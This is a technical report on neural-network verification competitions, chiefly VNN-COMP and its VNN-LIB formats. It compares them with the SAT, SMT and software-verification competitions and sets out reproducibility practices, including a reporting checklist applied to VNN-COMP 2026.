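Shared formats let the organisers give every tool the same network file, property file and time limit. In 2021 they still installed each tool by hand, often after debugging with its developers. Since 2022, according to Brix and colleagues, a team has only had to enter the location of its code on a website, which starts a cloud machine, installs the tool and runs it on the chosen benchmarks. Teams can repeat this as often as they like.

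This automation allowed the competition to include more benchmarks. It had five in 2020, 12 in 2022 and 30 in 2026, when they contained 3,618 instances. A shared format for counterexamples, introduced in 2022, let the organisers replay them. Researchers can also run the same files outside the competition, which makes it much easier to include several rival tools in a paper's comparison.

### Different readings of version 1.0

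VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal definition of its syntax. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers therefore supported "mutually incompatible variants" of the language. The format also had no standard parser (the part of a program that reads the file), so each team wrote its own or adapted another's. VNN-COMP's 2025 website pointed to two packages. The documentation of one, David Shriver's *vnnlib*, describes the package's coverage by comparison with an example parser that Stanley Bak had written for the competition. That script apparently served as an informal definition of the language.

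A parser that rejects a file does limited harm, because the instance counts as undecided. A parser that accepts the file but misreads it does more, because the verifier then solves a different problem and may report a definite but wrong answer. The tool RPM misread property files this way in 2021.

Descriptions of version 1.0 still conflict. Ladner and colleagues write that it couldn't express linear arithmetic constraints, such as a limit on $Y_0 - 2X_1$, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0. Both may be right in a sense. The notation borrowed from SMT-LIB includes arithmetic, but benchmark authors couldn't rely on tools to accept it.

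### Moving part of the property into the network

When benchmark authors couldn't state a condition in the property file, they added it to the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark checks whether a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear approximation:

$$Ax + b + U_{lb} \;\le\; N(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + U_{ub}.$$

The limits on the output depend on the input $x$, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer. This layer can calculate $N(x) - Ax$, so the property file only has to compare the result with the constants $b + U_{lb}$ and $b + U_{ub}$.

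The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf needed a larger addition to its networks. The original networks predict how to run a grid and use only matrix multiplications and ReLU. Checking a prediction against the physical constraints requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB doesn't have, so the proposers built the whole calculation into the network.

These additions change which tools can take part. A verifier that supports only ReLU networks could handle the original predictor, but not the version with sines and cosines. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a tool supports functions that belong to the property. Roy and colleagues also object that the verified file is no longer the one people deploy.

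Benchmark authors also reshape networks to suit the tools. The networks in the TLL benchmark naturally have several parallel paths, but many tools accept only a single chain of layers. Its proposer, James Ferlez, therefore stacked the paths into ordinary fully connected layers with many zero weights. The original design of the learned database index in nn4sys uses one network to choose among several others. The benchmark's proposers trained one larger network instead, so a proof about it doesn't carry over to the original design.

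### VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia asked the community for comments on a new version in July 2025 and announced its release that December. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, and its developers also provide a parser in C++ that works from Python and Julia. After a line with the version number, the example above would start like this:

```
(declare-network classifier
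  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.4))
```

The file now gives the shape and number type of every input and output. One property can involve several inputs, the values inside a hidden layer, or several networks. For example, a network is monotonic if raising its inputs never lowers its output, so a counterexample consists of two inputs:

$$\exists x, x' :\; x \le x' \;\wedge\; N(x) > N(x').$$

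Under version 1.0, authors had to merge two copies of $N$ into one network, and a verifier couldn't easily detect that the halves were identical. Version 2.0 lets authors declare the network twice and mark the second copy as equal to the first, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

Number types matter even in the two-input example, where the only counterexample is (0.4, 0.4). No 32-bit number equals 0.4. The nearest is about 0.400000006, which is above the upper limit for $X_1$, and the next lower one is below the lower limit for $X_0$. A tool that reads the limits as exact decimals but searches only 32-bit inputs would correctly answer unsat. A tool that works with exact real numbers would answer sat, and so would one that first rounds the limits to 32 bits, because it would find a tie at 0.400000006.

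Version 2.0 makes authors choose a type. If they choose `real`, verifiers can treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but the result may not hold for the rounded arithmetic the network uses when it runs. If they choose `float32`, the meaning depends on how ONNX defines its operations, and ONNX has no formal definition of them. A working group has been preparing one for part of the standard since 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it has announced no release date.

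The new version would let the LinearizeNN proposers write their condition directly in the property file. It wouldn't help with ml4acopf, because the grammar allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

### Uptake in 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0 of the format. Tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back to 1.0 when a file used a feature they didn't support. SobolBox reads only 1.0. Two tools may therefore have read different files for the same instance, and any conversion error would have given them different problems. Ladner and colleagues don't list which version each tool used.

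The regular track also couldn't test the new features, since every property in it can be written in the old version. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. For each of these, the table shows how many of the 50 instances each tool solved. A dash means the results list no solved instances.

| Tool | Cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Smart Turn | Total (of 200) |
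|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Vibecheck | 49 | 38 | 50 | 50 | 187 |
| PyRAT | 49 | 40 | 50 | – | 139 |
| CORA | – | 32 | 47 | – | 79 |
| NNV | 19 | – | 50 | – | 69 |
| n2v | 39 | – | – | – | 39 |

The other seven tools solved none, though some of their teams hadn't entered these benchmarks. NeuralSAT's team, for example, took part only in the regular track. Six tools is still a good start for a format released seven months before the competition. However, every solved instance of the last two benchmarks was sat, so their results show that tools can read the new files and find counterexamples, but not how well they prove such properties.

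The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year. If most teams adopt the official parser, differences in syntax should largely disappear. But a bug in that parser would affect every tool that uses it in the same way, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal it.

### DNNV as a translator

DNNV, which König and colleagues used to run their CPU verifiers, translates each problem into a format the verifier accepts, so the tools don't all have to read the same files. It takes an ONNX network and a property written in DNNV's own Python-based language, runs the verifier, and checks any counterexample by running the network on it.

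DNNV can also rewrite networks that a verifier doesn't support. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, which shifts and scales the values from the previous layer. If that layer computes $Wx + b$, the two steps combine into one:

$$\gamma\,\frac{(Wx+b)-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta \;=\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}W\,x \;+\; \frac{\gamma(b-\mu)}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with new weights, so a verifier that doesn't support batch normalisation can process it. DNNV can also change the form of a property. MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties, so for other properties DNNV adds layers that classify each output as a violation or not. MIPVerify then checks whether this new classifier always gives the same label.

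These changes raised the number of working pairs from 68 to 166 out of 223. nnenum could run on 13 of the 19 benchmarks instead of one. A comparison through DNNV therefore depends less on which formats each team had time to support.

DNNV translates networks into a form each verifier accepts, so results obtained through it depend on the translation as well as the verifier. The rewritten network is mathematically equivalent to the original but rounds differently, and it may be easier or harder to verify. DNNV can also fail on its own or include an outdated version of a verifier, as it did with VeriNet. When several verifiers return the same number of errors through a shared interface, researchers should check the interface before blaming the verifiers.

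### Differences that remain

Within one benchmark, the formats fix the limits on the inputs and the condition on the outputs, which removes a common source of confusion about normalisation. In an example by Shriver and colleagues for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, the code subtracts 0.2860 from each pixel and divides by 0.3530. It also divides the radius by 0.3530, so a radius of 0.1 still allows a change of 0.1 in the original pixel, or 25 of the 255 brightness steps. Without this rescaling, the same radius would allow a change of only 0.0353, or 9 steps. A VNN-LIB file lists the final input limits, so every tool gets the same ones. If two papers each report a radius of 0.1 but don't publish their files, they may have used different limits.

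The order of the inputs can still cause errors. Version 1.0 numbers them in a single list, but software can store a colour image colour by colour, which makes $X_1$ the red value of the second pixel, or pixel by pixel, which makes it the green value of the first pixel. A tool that confuses the two orders verifies a scrambled image. The indices in version 2.0 make this mistake less likely.

Tools that use the same formats can still support different operations. In 2021, ERAN supported 22 ONNX operations, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. In 2026, Agate couldn't process operations whose output shape depends on the input, and its parser rejected strict inequalities such as `>`. Version 2.0 includes a standard command for listing what a tool supports. Organisers could use it to report unsupported instances separately from those that a tool tried and failed to solve.

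Shared formats also don't make tools calculate in the same way. The 2026 cruise-control benchmark has 50 instances, all available only in version 2.0. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples each. These total 51, so at least one instance must have been marked correct for both unsat and sat. The likely cause is a counterexample accepted only within the output tolerance, which can't refute a proof. Vibecheck got the full 490 points for its 49 answers, so such a counterexample seems to earn as many points as an exact one.

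## What do the SAT, SMT and software verification competitions do differently?

VNN-COMP began in 2020, 28 years after the first contest for SAT solvers. The older SAT, SMT and software verification competitions differ from it mainly in the evidence they require for an answer and in how they penalize wrong answers.

### SAT: a proof for every unsat answer

A SAT solver takes a logical formula, like those behind the SAT ReLU benchmark, and must either find values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist.

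The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, which counts an unsolved instance as twice the time limit. The 2026 main track limits solvers to 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes per instance, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. PAR-2 rewards speed, so the solver with the most solved instances doesn't always win. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the ranking of parallel solvers on satisfiable instances, the first-, second- and third-placed solvers solved 171, 169 and 172 instances.

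In the main track, a sat answer must include values that satisfy the formula, and an unsat answer must include a proof. The proof is usually a long list of new clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. For example, "x or y" and "not x or y" together imply "y". If the list ends in a contradiction, the formula has no solution. A separate program checks the proof, and SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists checkers that their developers have formally verified.

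A solver that gives a wrong answer or a wrong proof can't win any award, according to SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. But if the proof checker runs out of time, the instance counts as unsolved. In 2025 the checker had 45,000 seconds, nine times as long as the solver.

The parallel track requires no proofs for unsat answers. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group SAtRes, states that the group's solver won the track with 300 solved instances, while a variant that checked its proofs as it ran did much worse. The variant also used a different underlying solver, so proof checking may explain only part of the drop.

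Each main-track team in the SAT Competition has to contribute 20 new instances. At least ten must take the old solver MiniSat more than a minute, but the team's own solver must be able to solve them within an hour. Each participant can enter up to four solvers, and the same program with different command-line options counts as a separate solver. AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete for separate awards and can't win the regular prizes. That rule would have prevented Vibecheck, the official runner-up of VNN-COMP 2026, from earning that place.

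### SMT: several winners for the same problems

Like a SAT solver, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether a formula can be satisfied, but its formulas can also contain integers, real numbers, arrays or fixed-length binary numbers. SMT-COMP groups problems into divisions by the kind of formula. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets a limit of 20 minutes per problem on four processor cores in the main track.

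The main track has five rankings:

- **Parallel** counts everything a solver answers within 20 minutes.
- **Sequential** counts only answers that took at most 20 minutes of CPU time, added up over all cores.
- **Sat** and **unsat** each use only the problems with that answer.
- **24 seconds** shortens the time limit.

The results for one kind of formula, fixed-length binary numbers with quantifiers such as "for all", show why this is useful. SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists these counts for the top three solvers on 1,040 problems:

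| Solver | Solved | Sat | Unsat | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 952 | 225 | 727 | 689 |
| YicesQS | 886 | 230 | 656 | 842 |
| Bitwuzla | 839 | 232 | 607 | 792 |

Each solver wins at least one ranking. The overall winner, cvc5, is a poor choice for someone who needs answers within seconds, which a single total would not have shown.

SMT-COMP ranks solvers by errors first, so a solver with one wrong answer in a division ranks below every solver with none, however many problems it solves. This rule works only where the organisers know the correct answer. Where they don't, they remove the problem from the results if two solvers with otherwise clean records disagree, and accept the solvers' answer if none disagree. A false unsat answer can therefore earn credit in SMT-COMP's main track, as it can in VNN-COMP. Separate tracks check the solutions behind sat answers and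 the subsets of conditions that solvers report as contradictory.

The organisers draw the problems at random from a public library, leaving out those that every solver solved in under a second in earlier years. They scramble each file so that solvers can't identify it from its text, and remove labels that could reveal the answer. The seed for the random draw combines numbers supplied by the teams with the opening value of a New York stock index, so the organisers can't choose a seed that favours anyone.

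### Software verification: known answers and witnesses

A software verifier checks a program instead of a formula, for example to show that a C program never accesses memory it shouldn't. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition with 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java. Each task has an expected answer, and participants can challenge answers they think are wrong.

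| Verifier's answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds | +2 | −32 |
| The property fails | +1 | −16 |

In SV-COMP, a proof earns twice as many points as a found error, and a false proof loses twice as many as a false alarm. Either mistake cancels the points from 16 correct answers of the same kind, close to the 15 in VNN-COMP. Unlike VNN-COMP, SV-COMP can penalise a false proof even if no competing tool finds the error.

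An answer usually earns points only if it comes with a *witness* that another program, called a validator, confirms. A violation witness guides the validator to the error. A correctness witness gives facts that help it repeat the proof, such as "this counter never exceeds 10". The verifier gets 15 minutes of CPU time, while the validator gets 90 seconds for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness. The organisers cut the limit for correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to five in 2026 to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

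SV-COMP still accepts some proofs without witnesses, such as those for C programs that use arrays or floating-point numbers, because the witness formats and validators aren't ready for these programs yet.

SV-COMP also scales its scores so that large categories don't dominate. If category $i$ has $n_i$ tasks and a verifier scores $s_i$ points on it, the score for a group of $k$ categories is

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{s_i}{n_i}\right)\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i}{k}.$$

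The first factor adds up the points per task, and the second is the average category size. Unlike VNN-COMP's scaling, this scaling doesn't depend on the best tool's result.

Both SV-COMP and SMT-COMP run their tools with BenchExec, a program that limits and measures CPU time and memory. SV-COMP gives a verifier 15 minutes of CPU time, summed over four processing units. In SMT-COMP, BenchExec also deletes all files that a solver creates during a run, so the solver can't reuse earlier results. This would affect at least one VNN-COMP tool, SobolBox. Its developer writes in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it stores samples and output bounds to save time in later runs.

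### The four sets of rules

| | SAT Competition | SMT-COMP | SV-COMP | VNN-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of ranking | PAR-2 over a track | Errors, then correct answers, then time, in each division | Points, scaled by category size | Points, scaled by the best tool on each benchmark |
| Penalty for a wrong answer | Disqualification | Place below all error-free solvers in the division | 16 or 32 points | 150 points, with 10 for a correct answer |
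| Evidence required | Solution for sat, proof for unsat | None in the main track | Confirmed witness, with exceptions | Counterexample for sat, none for unsat |
| Tuning | Up to four solvers per participant | On the public library, but files are scrambled | On the public tasks, during a training phase | Separate settings for each benchmark |
| Hardware | CPU | CPU, four cores | CPU, four processing units | Machines of similar price, with or without a GPU |
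| Who picks the problems | Teams supply many; a script compiles the set | Random draw by the organisers | Anyone can contribute | Anyone can propose; participants vote on the track |

The SAT and SMT columns describe the main tracks. Tuning a tool to the test problems is easiest in SV-COMP, because teams see their results on the public tasks and can resubmit before the final run. VNN-COMP makes this harder by generating new instances.

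### VNN-COMP 2026 under other rules

SMT-COMP also has an overall ranking, which we can apply to VNN-COMP by treating each benchmark as a division. For a benchmark with $N$ instances, a tool that solves $n$ of them gets

$$\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^2\log_{10}N \quad\text{without errors, and}\quad -2\log_{10}N \quad\text{with any error.}$$

The square rewards tools that solve nearly everything, and the logarithm gives large benchmarks somewhat more weight. The table shows the result for the 24 regular-track benchmarks and separate rankings by the number of sat and unsat answers.

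| Tool | Official place | Place by sat | Place by unsat | Place by SMT-COMP's overall rule | Score under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 35.5 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 38.7 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 28.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 17.4 |
| NNV | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 16.7 |
| CORA | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 12.0 |
| Bright | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 18.2 |
| n2v | 8 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 13.0 |
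| SuperSimple | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 4.5 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 1.1 |
| nnenum | 11 | 11 | 9 | 12 | −12.5 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Agate | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 | −65.9 |

Counting sat and unsat answers separately changes most of the rankings below second place. SMT-COMP's overall rule also changes the winner, because α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer on SoundnessBench. Without that error, α,β-CROWN would have scored 40.8 and won. Bright rises from seventh to fourth, mainly because it made no errors, while NeuralSAT made errors on two benchmarks.

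The SAT Competition's even stricter rule would disqualify eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, because each has at least one incorrect result. Vibecheck would win, followed by PyRAT. None of the unsat answers would count, since no tool had to submit proofs.

Scaling scores as SV-COMP does would have little effect at the top of VNN-COMP's ranking. If VNN-COMP kept its own points but divided them by the maximum possible on each benchmark, instead of by the best tool's result, α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck would shrink from 65.4 to about 54 points.

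Denying α,β-CROWN first place over one wrong answer seems fair only if that answer was a false proof, and the published totals don't show whether it was.

### Neural networks as C programs

Researchers have also tested software verifiers directly on neural networks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) expanded the 2023 benchmark NeuroCodeBench to 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers know the correct answer for each program, either from how they built it or from other methods such as trying every possible input.

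Eight software verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of its definite answers was wrong. Under SV-COMP's scoring, 11 correct answers earn at most 22 points, if all are proofs, and three wrong ones lose at least 48, if all are false alarms. The average score would therefore be negative.

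One suspected cause was that the verifiers don't fully support C's standard mathematical functions, such as tanh. But supplying code for these functions hardly improved the results. The verifiers also couldn't reliably check more than one network layer at a time.

These results don't show that neural network verifiers are more reliable than software verifiers, because every wrong answer on NeuroCodeBench can be identified, while a false proof in VNN-COMP is found only if another competitor refutes it. The tools also solve different problems, since most neural network verifiers treat the network as an exact formula, but a software verifier has to account for how the computer rounds each result.

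In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but a program that computes it in 32-bit arithmetic can return a smaller value for a larger input. For example, it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input of 15.00000286.

Publishing the benchmark seems to have helped. Manino and colleagues report that most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after the first version came out. The expanded version joined SV-COMP's official tasks in 2026 and has had a more moderate effect so far.

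### What VNN-COMP can't easily copy

The older competitions can limit CPU time because their tools run on CPUs. Ten of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 ran on a machine with a GPU, and a CPU time limit would not count the GPU's work. SMT-COMP's sequential ranking therefore has no obvious equivalent for these tools.

Scrambling is also harder with networks. Organisers could reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, without changing the function in exact arithmetic, but the different rounding could invalidate a borderline counterexample. Reordering wouldn't disguise a benchmark like ACAS Xu either, because a tool can recognise it from the size of its networks.

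SV-COMP's penalties depend on known answers, which VNN-COMP mostly lacks. Only the SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench benchmarks were built with answers known in advance, and together they have 160 of the regular track's 3,373 instances, less than 5%.

Requiring proofs for unsat answers would be the most valuable change and probably the most expensive. Even in the SAT Competition, where proofs have been standard for years, some runs in 2025 crashed because the proofs needed too much memory to check. If VNN-COMP also gave checkers nine times the solving time limit, checking one tool's answers on the regular track could take up to 1,190 hours. Cheaper machines without GPUs could do some of the checking, but the checkers would first have to support the networks in the competition.

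An easier first step would be something like SV-COMP's correctness witnesses. A verifier could list the cases into which it split a problem, and a second verifier could prove each case again without searching for the splits. This would catch many bugs, but not bugs in a library that both verifiers use, such as the pooling error in auto_LiRPA.

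## What must a paper report for its comparison to be reproduced?

A reader who doubts a results table can check it in three ways:

- **Repeat** the run with the same tools, instances and settings, and see whether the answers are the same.
- **Reproduce** the table by recalculating it from the published answers, without running a verifier.
- **Replicate** the finding on new instances, such as other images or networks.

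Researchers don't use these words consistently, but the three checks catch different mistakes. If a script counts every timeout as zero seconds, repeating the run gives the same wrong mean runtime, and only recalculating it from the raw answers exposes the error. If a verifier leads because the first hundred images happen to suit it, repeating the run and recalculating the results will confirm its lead, and only testing on new instances will reveal the problem.

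### Artifact evaluation

Verification conferences such as CAV and TACAS use *artifact evaluation* to check whether experiments can be repeated. Authors submit their software and data, usually packaged with everything needed to run them. Volunteers install the package, rerun some of the experiments and award a badge if it works. The volunteers have limited time, so authors often supply shorter versions of long experiments. König and colleagues' study, for example, took 16 years of CPU time, so no volunteer could have rerun all of it.

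A badge is also weak evidence that a comparison was fair. A package can run perfectly even if the comparison uses a hundred favourable images and badly configured baselines.

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invites teams to publish a short paper about their tool or benchmark, an idea taken from SV-COMP. These papers explain how a tool works, but they don't document the version that competed, because they were due on May 15, 2026, and teams could change their tools until at least June 30.

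### What is already public

VNN-COMP publishes the network and property files, each tool's results and the scripts that calculate the scores. Teams must supply scripts that install and run their tools. Most also give a *commit hash*, a code that identifies the exact version of a program's source.

The evaluation platform that the organisers released in 2026 also lets outsiders repeat a run. According to Ladner and colleagues, it runs a tool in a Docker container on the user's own server, following the same steps as on Amazon's machines. The platform doesn't standardise the hardware, so a tool that times out on one machine can finish on another with a faster graphics card.

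König and colleagues published their experimental data and their collection of 79 networks. They had complained that the field has no agreed evaluation protocols, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from the literature. Published data also let them reanalyse the results of VNN-COMP 2022 without rerunning any verifier. They found that in the category for fully connected networks, two competitive tools, nnenum and PeregriNN, each solved many instances that the other did not. The official ranking did not show this.

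### Proposals from certified training

Research on certified training has a similar problem with comparisons. Most of its methods have a setting that trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. The method MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{ver}}$ is a loss based on provable bounds and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under an attack. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on provable robustness.

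In their 2026 paper on evaluating certified training, Kaulen and colleagues criticise three habits. Researchers report one configuration per method, so the winner depends on which trade-off they chose. In most papers, they don't disclose how they tuned their settings or what they optimised for. They also commonly tune on the test set, which inflates the results.

Shared software solves part of this problem. CTBench, a library and benchmark by Mao and colleagues, puts several methods in one code base and tunes them with up to 250 trials per benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues object that it still picks a single trade-off, often one that favours certified accuracy. They propose comparing whole Pareto fronts instead, and they built this approach into their own library, CTRAIN. Every method gets 300 trials per benchmark, in three searches of 100. A fast incomplete verifier scores each trial, and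 α,β-CROWN then checks the best configurations.

The table compares results from the original papers with configurations that this search found. Each pair gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Images and radius | Method | Original paper | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
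| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |

In the original papers, MTL-IBP has higher standard and certified accuracy than SABR on both datasets. After the search, SABR is better where standard accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, but only by a small margin on CIFAR-10. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, all four methods in the main comparison contribute to the combined front, including plain interval bound propagation (IBP), the oldest of them.

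Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences above 0.5 percentage points as significant because 0.5 was the largest standard deviation they found when retraining configurations with three seeds. But if 100 configurations were equally good and had that standard deviation, the best would score about 1.25 points above their average by chance. SABR's gain of 1.27 points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely larger than that, though its gain of 8.4 points on TinyImageNet is far too large to be due to chance.

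They also tuned on the test set, to stay comparable with earlier work, and then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. If the networks in the second search trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, part of the drop comes from less training data.

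They retrained published configurations in CTRAIN to rule out their own code as the source of the gains. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy fell from 34.64% to 32.33%, and IBP's from 34.97% to 33.63%. Both drops are well beyond their threshold of 0.5 points, so calling the differences negligible, as they do, is too generous. The comparisons for SABR and CROWN-IBP are less informative because the published figures come from a different verification method or training setup. Still, CTRAIN mostly gave lower certified accuracies than the original code, so it is unlikely to explain the gains.

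### A checklist, tested on VNN-COMP 2026

The checklist below combines these practices. The second column lists a source that recommends or follows each one. Items marked "Inferred" follow from the problems described in earlier sections, but no source here proposes them as a standard. The last column shows how far the 2026 competition report and its public files meet each item.

| What to report | Source | VNN-COMP 2026 |
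|---|---|---|
| Network and property files, with time limits | Ladner and colleagues | Yes |
| How the instances were chosen, including the number each filter removed | Inferred | Partly |
| Exact version of each tool | Ladner and colleagues | 12 of 13 tools |
| Versions of the libraries and solvers used | Kaulen and colleagues | Stated for the counterexample check |
| Scripts that install and run each tool | Ladner and colleagues | Required from every team |
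| Settings, tuning effort and tuning data | Kaulen and colleagues | Tuning effort missing |
| Processor, graphics card and memory | Ladner and colleagues | Yes |
| Numerical precision of each run | Inferred | Not stated for most tools |
| Answer and running time for every instance | König and colleagues | Yes |
| Cause of each undecided result | König and colleagues | Not in the report's tables |
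| Script that calculates the scores | Ladner and colleagues | Yes |
| Licences needed | Ladner and colleagues | Yes, with gaps |
| Variation between runs or seeds, with intervals | Kaulen and colleagues | No |
| Order in which the instances ran | Inferred | Not stated |

#### What a reader can reconstruct

The scores are easy to reproduce. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on 21 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks. On the other three, it earned 440 points to the best tool's 530, 1,770 to 1,780, and 1,230 to 2,000. Its total is therefore

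$$100\left(21 + \tfrac{440}{530} + \tfrac{1770}{1780} + \tfrac{1230}{2000}\right) \approx 2344.0,$$

which matches the published score.

This calculation also settles a contradiction between two tables in the report. One lists 24 benchmarks in the regular track, while the other lists only 16 and assigns seven of the others, including ViT, VGGNet16 and traffic signs, to the extended track. With 16 benchmarks, no tool could score more than 1,600, so the first table must be right. The second was probably left over from 2025, because its tracks match that year's and the five benchmarks it omits are the ones new in 2026.

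#### What remains unclear

The report gives the same commit hash for NeuralSAT as the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. Either the team entered the same program twice, or nobody updated the hash. The first explanation is plausible. Code from July 2025 would predate the release of VNN-LIB 2.0, but it could still have read the benchmarks, because NeuralSAT's team entered only the regular track, where every benchmark also came in the old format.

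But the organisers penalised five of NeuralSAT's answers in the official 2025 ranking and 94 in 2026, including 86 on safeNLP. If the code was the same, something else must have caused the increase, perhaps new instances or the stricter check of counterexamples. Penalties for nnenum also rose, from none to 58, which suggests that the rules contributed, although nnenum's code had changed. Rerunning the listed version of NeuralSAT on safeNLP would help to identify the cause. It would take at most six hours and cost about $18, plus a Gurobi licence.

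α,β-CROWN, the winner, is the only tool without a commit hash. Its team links to a separate repository for the competition version, which works as long as nobody changes the code there. CTRAIN has a similar weakness, because Kaulen and colleagues identify the version they used by a branch name, and a branch can later contain different code. Even an exact commit may not be enough. If an installation script downloads the newest version of a library such as auto_LiRPA, the same tool can give different answers a year later.

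Readers also can't always tell whether a tool failed on a benchmark or never ran on it, because the report leaves out tools that timed out on every instance. Readers should be able to check this in the teams' lists of benchmarks, but some are out of date. nnenum's list omits cersyve and the malware benchmark, though the report gives results for nnenum on both. NNV's list omits four extended-track benchmarks on which NNV solved instances. Organisers could avoid such errors by generating these lists from the result files.

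Seven benchmarks have no description, including all six in the extended track. Anyone can run their files, but the report doesn't explain how the proposers chose the instances. Someone who wanted to replicate a result on new instances of the same kind would have to work that out from the files.

Running times are harder to reproduce than answers. NNV took 98.3 seconds on the first ACAS Xu instance but 19.3 on the second. The difference is probably a one-time delay while MATLAB started up, which would have fallen on another instance if they had been run in a different order. The delay didn't matter under the 116-second limit, but it could have made NNV time out under safeNLP's 20-second limit.

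### What it costs to check

Rerunning the whole study by König and colleagues would cost about $26,000 at the cloud prices in their cost comparison, with $6,500 going to 16 years of CPU time and $19,000 to one year on a GPU. An exact repeat would also need their graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, which Nvidia no longer makes. VNN-COMP offered the same Amazon machines in 2025 and 2026, but Amazon can withdraw them or change their prices. Licences add to the cost for anyone outside a university.

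Shorter time limits can cut the cost of reproducing a comparison without changing its conclusions, as they did for Kaulen and colleagues' Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10. If a paper publishes its answers for every instance, readers can also check a random sample. Rerunning one tool on 100 instances from the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 would take about four hours at most and cost around $12. If 3% of the published answers couldn't be repeated, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
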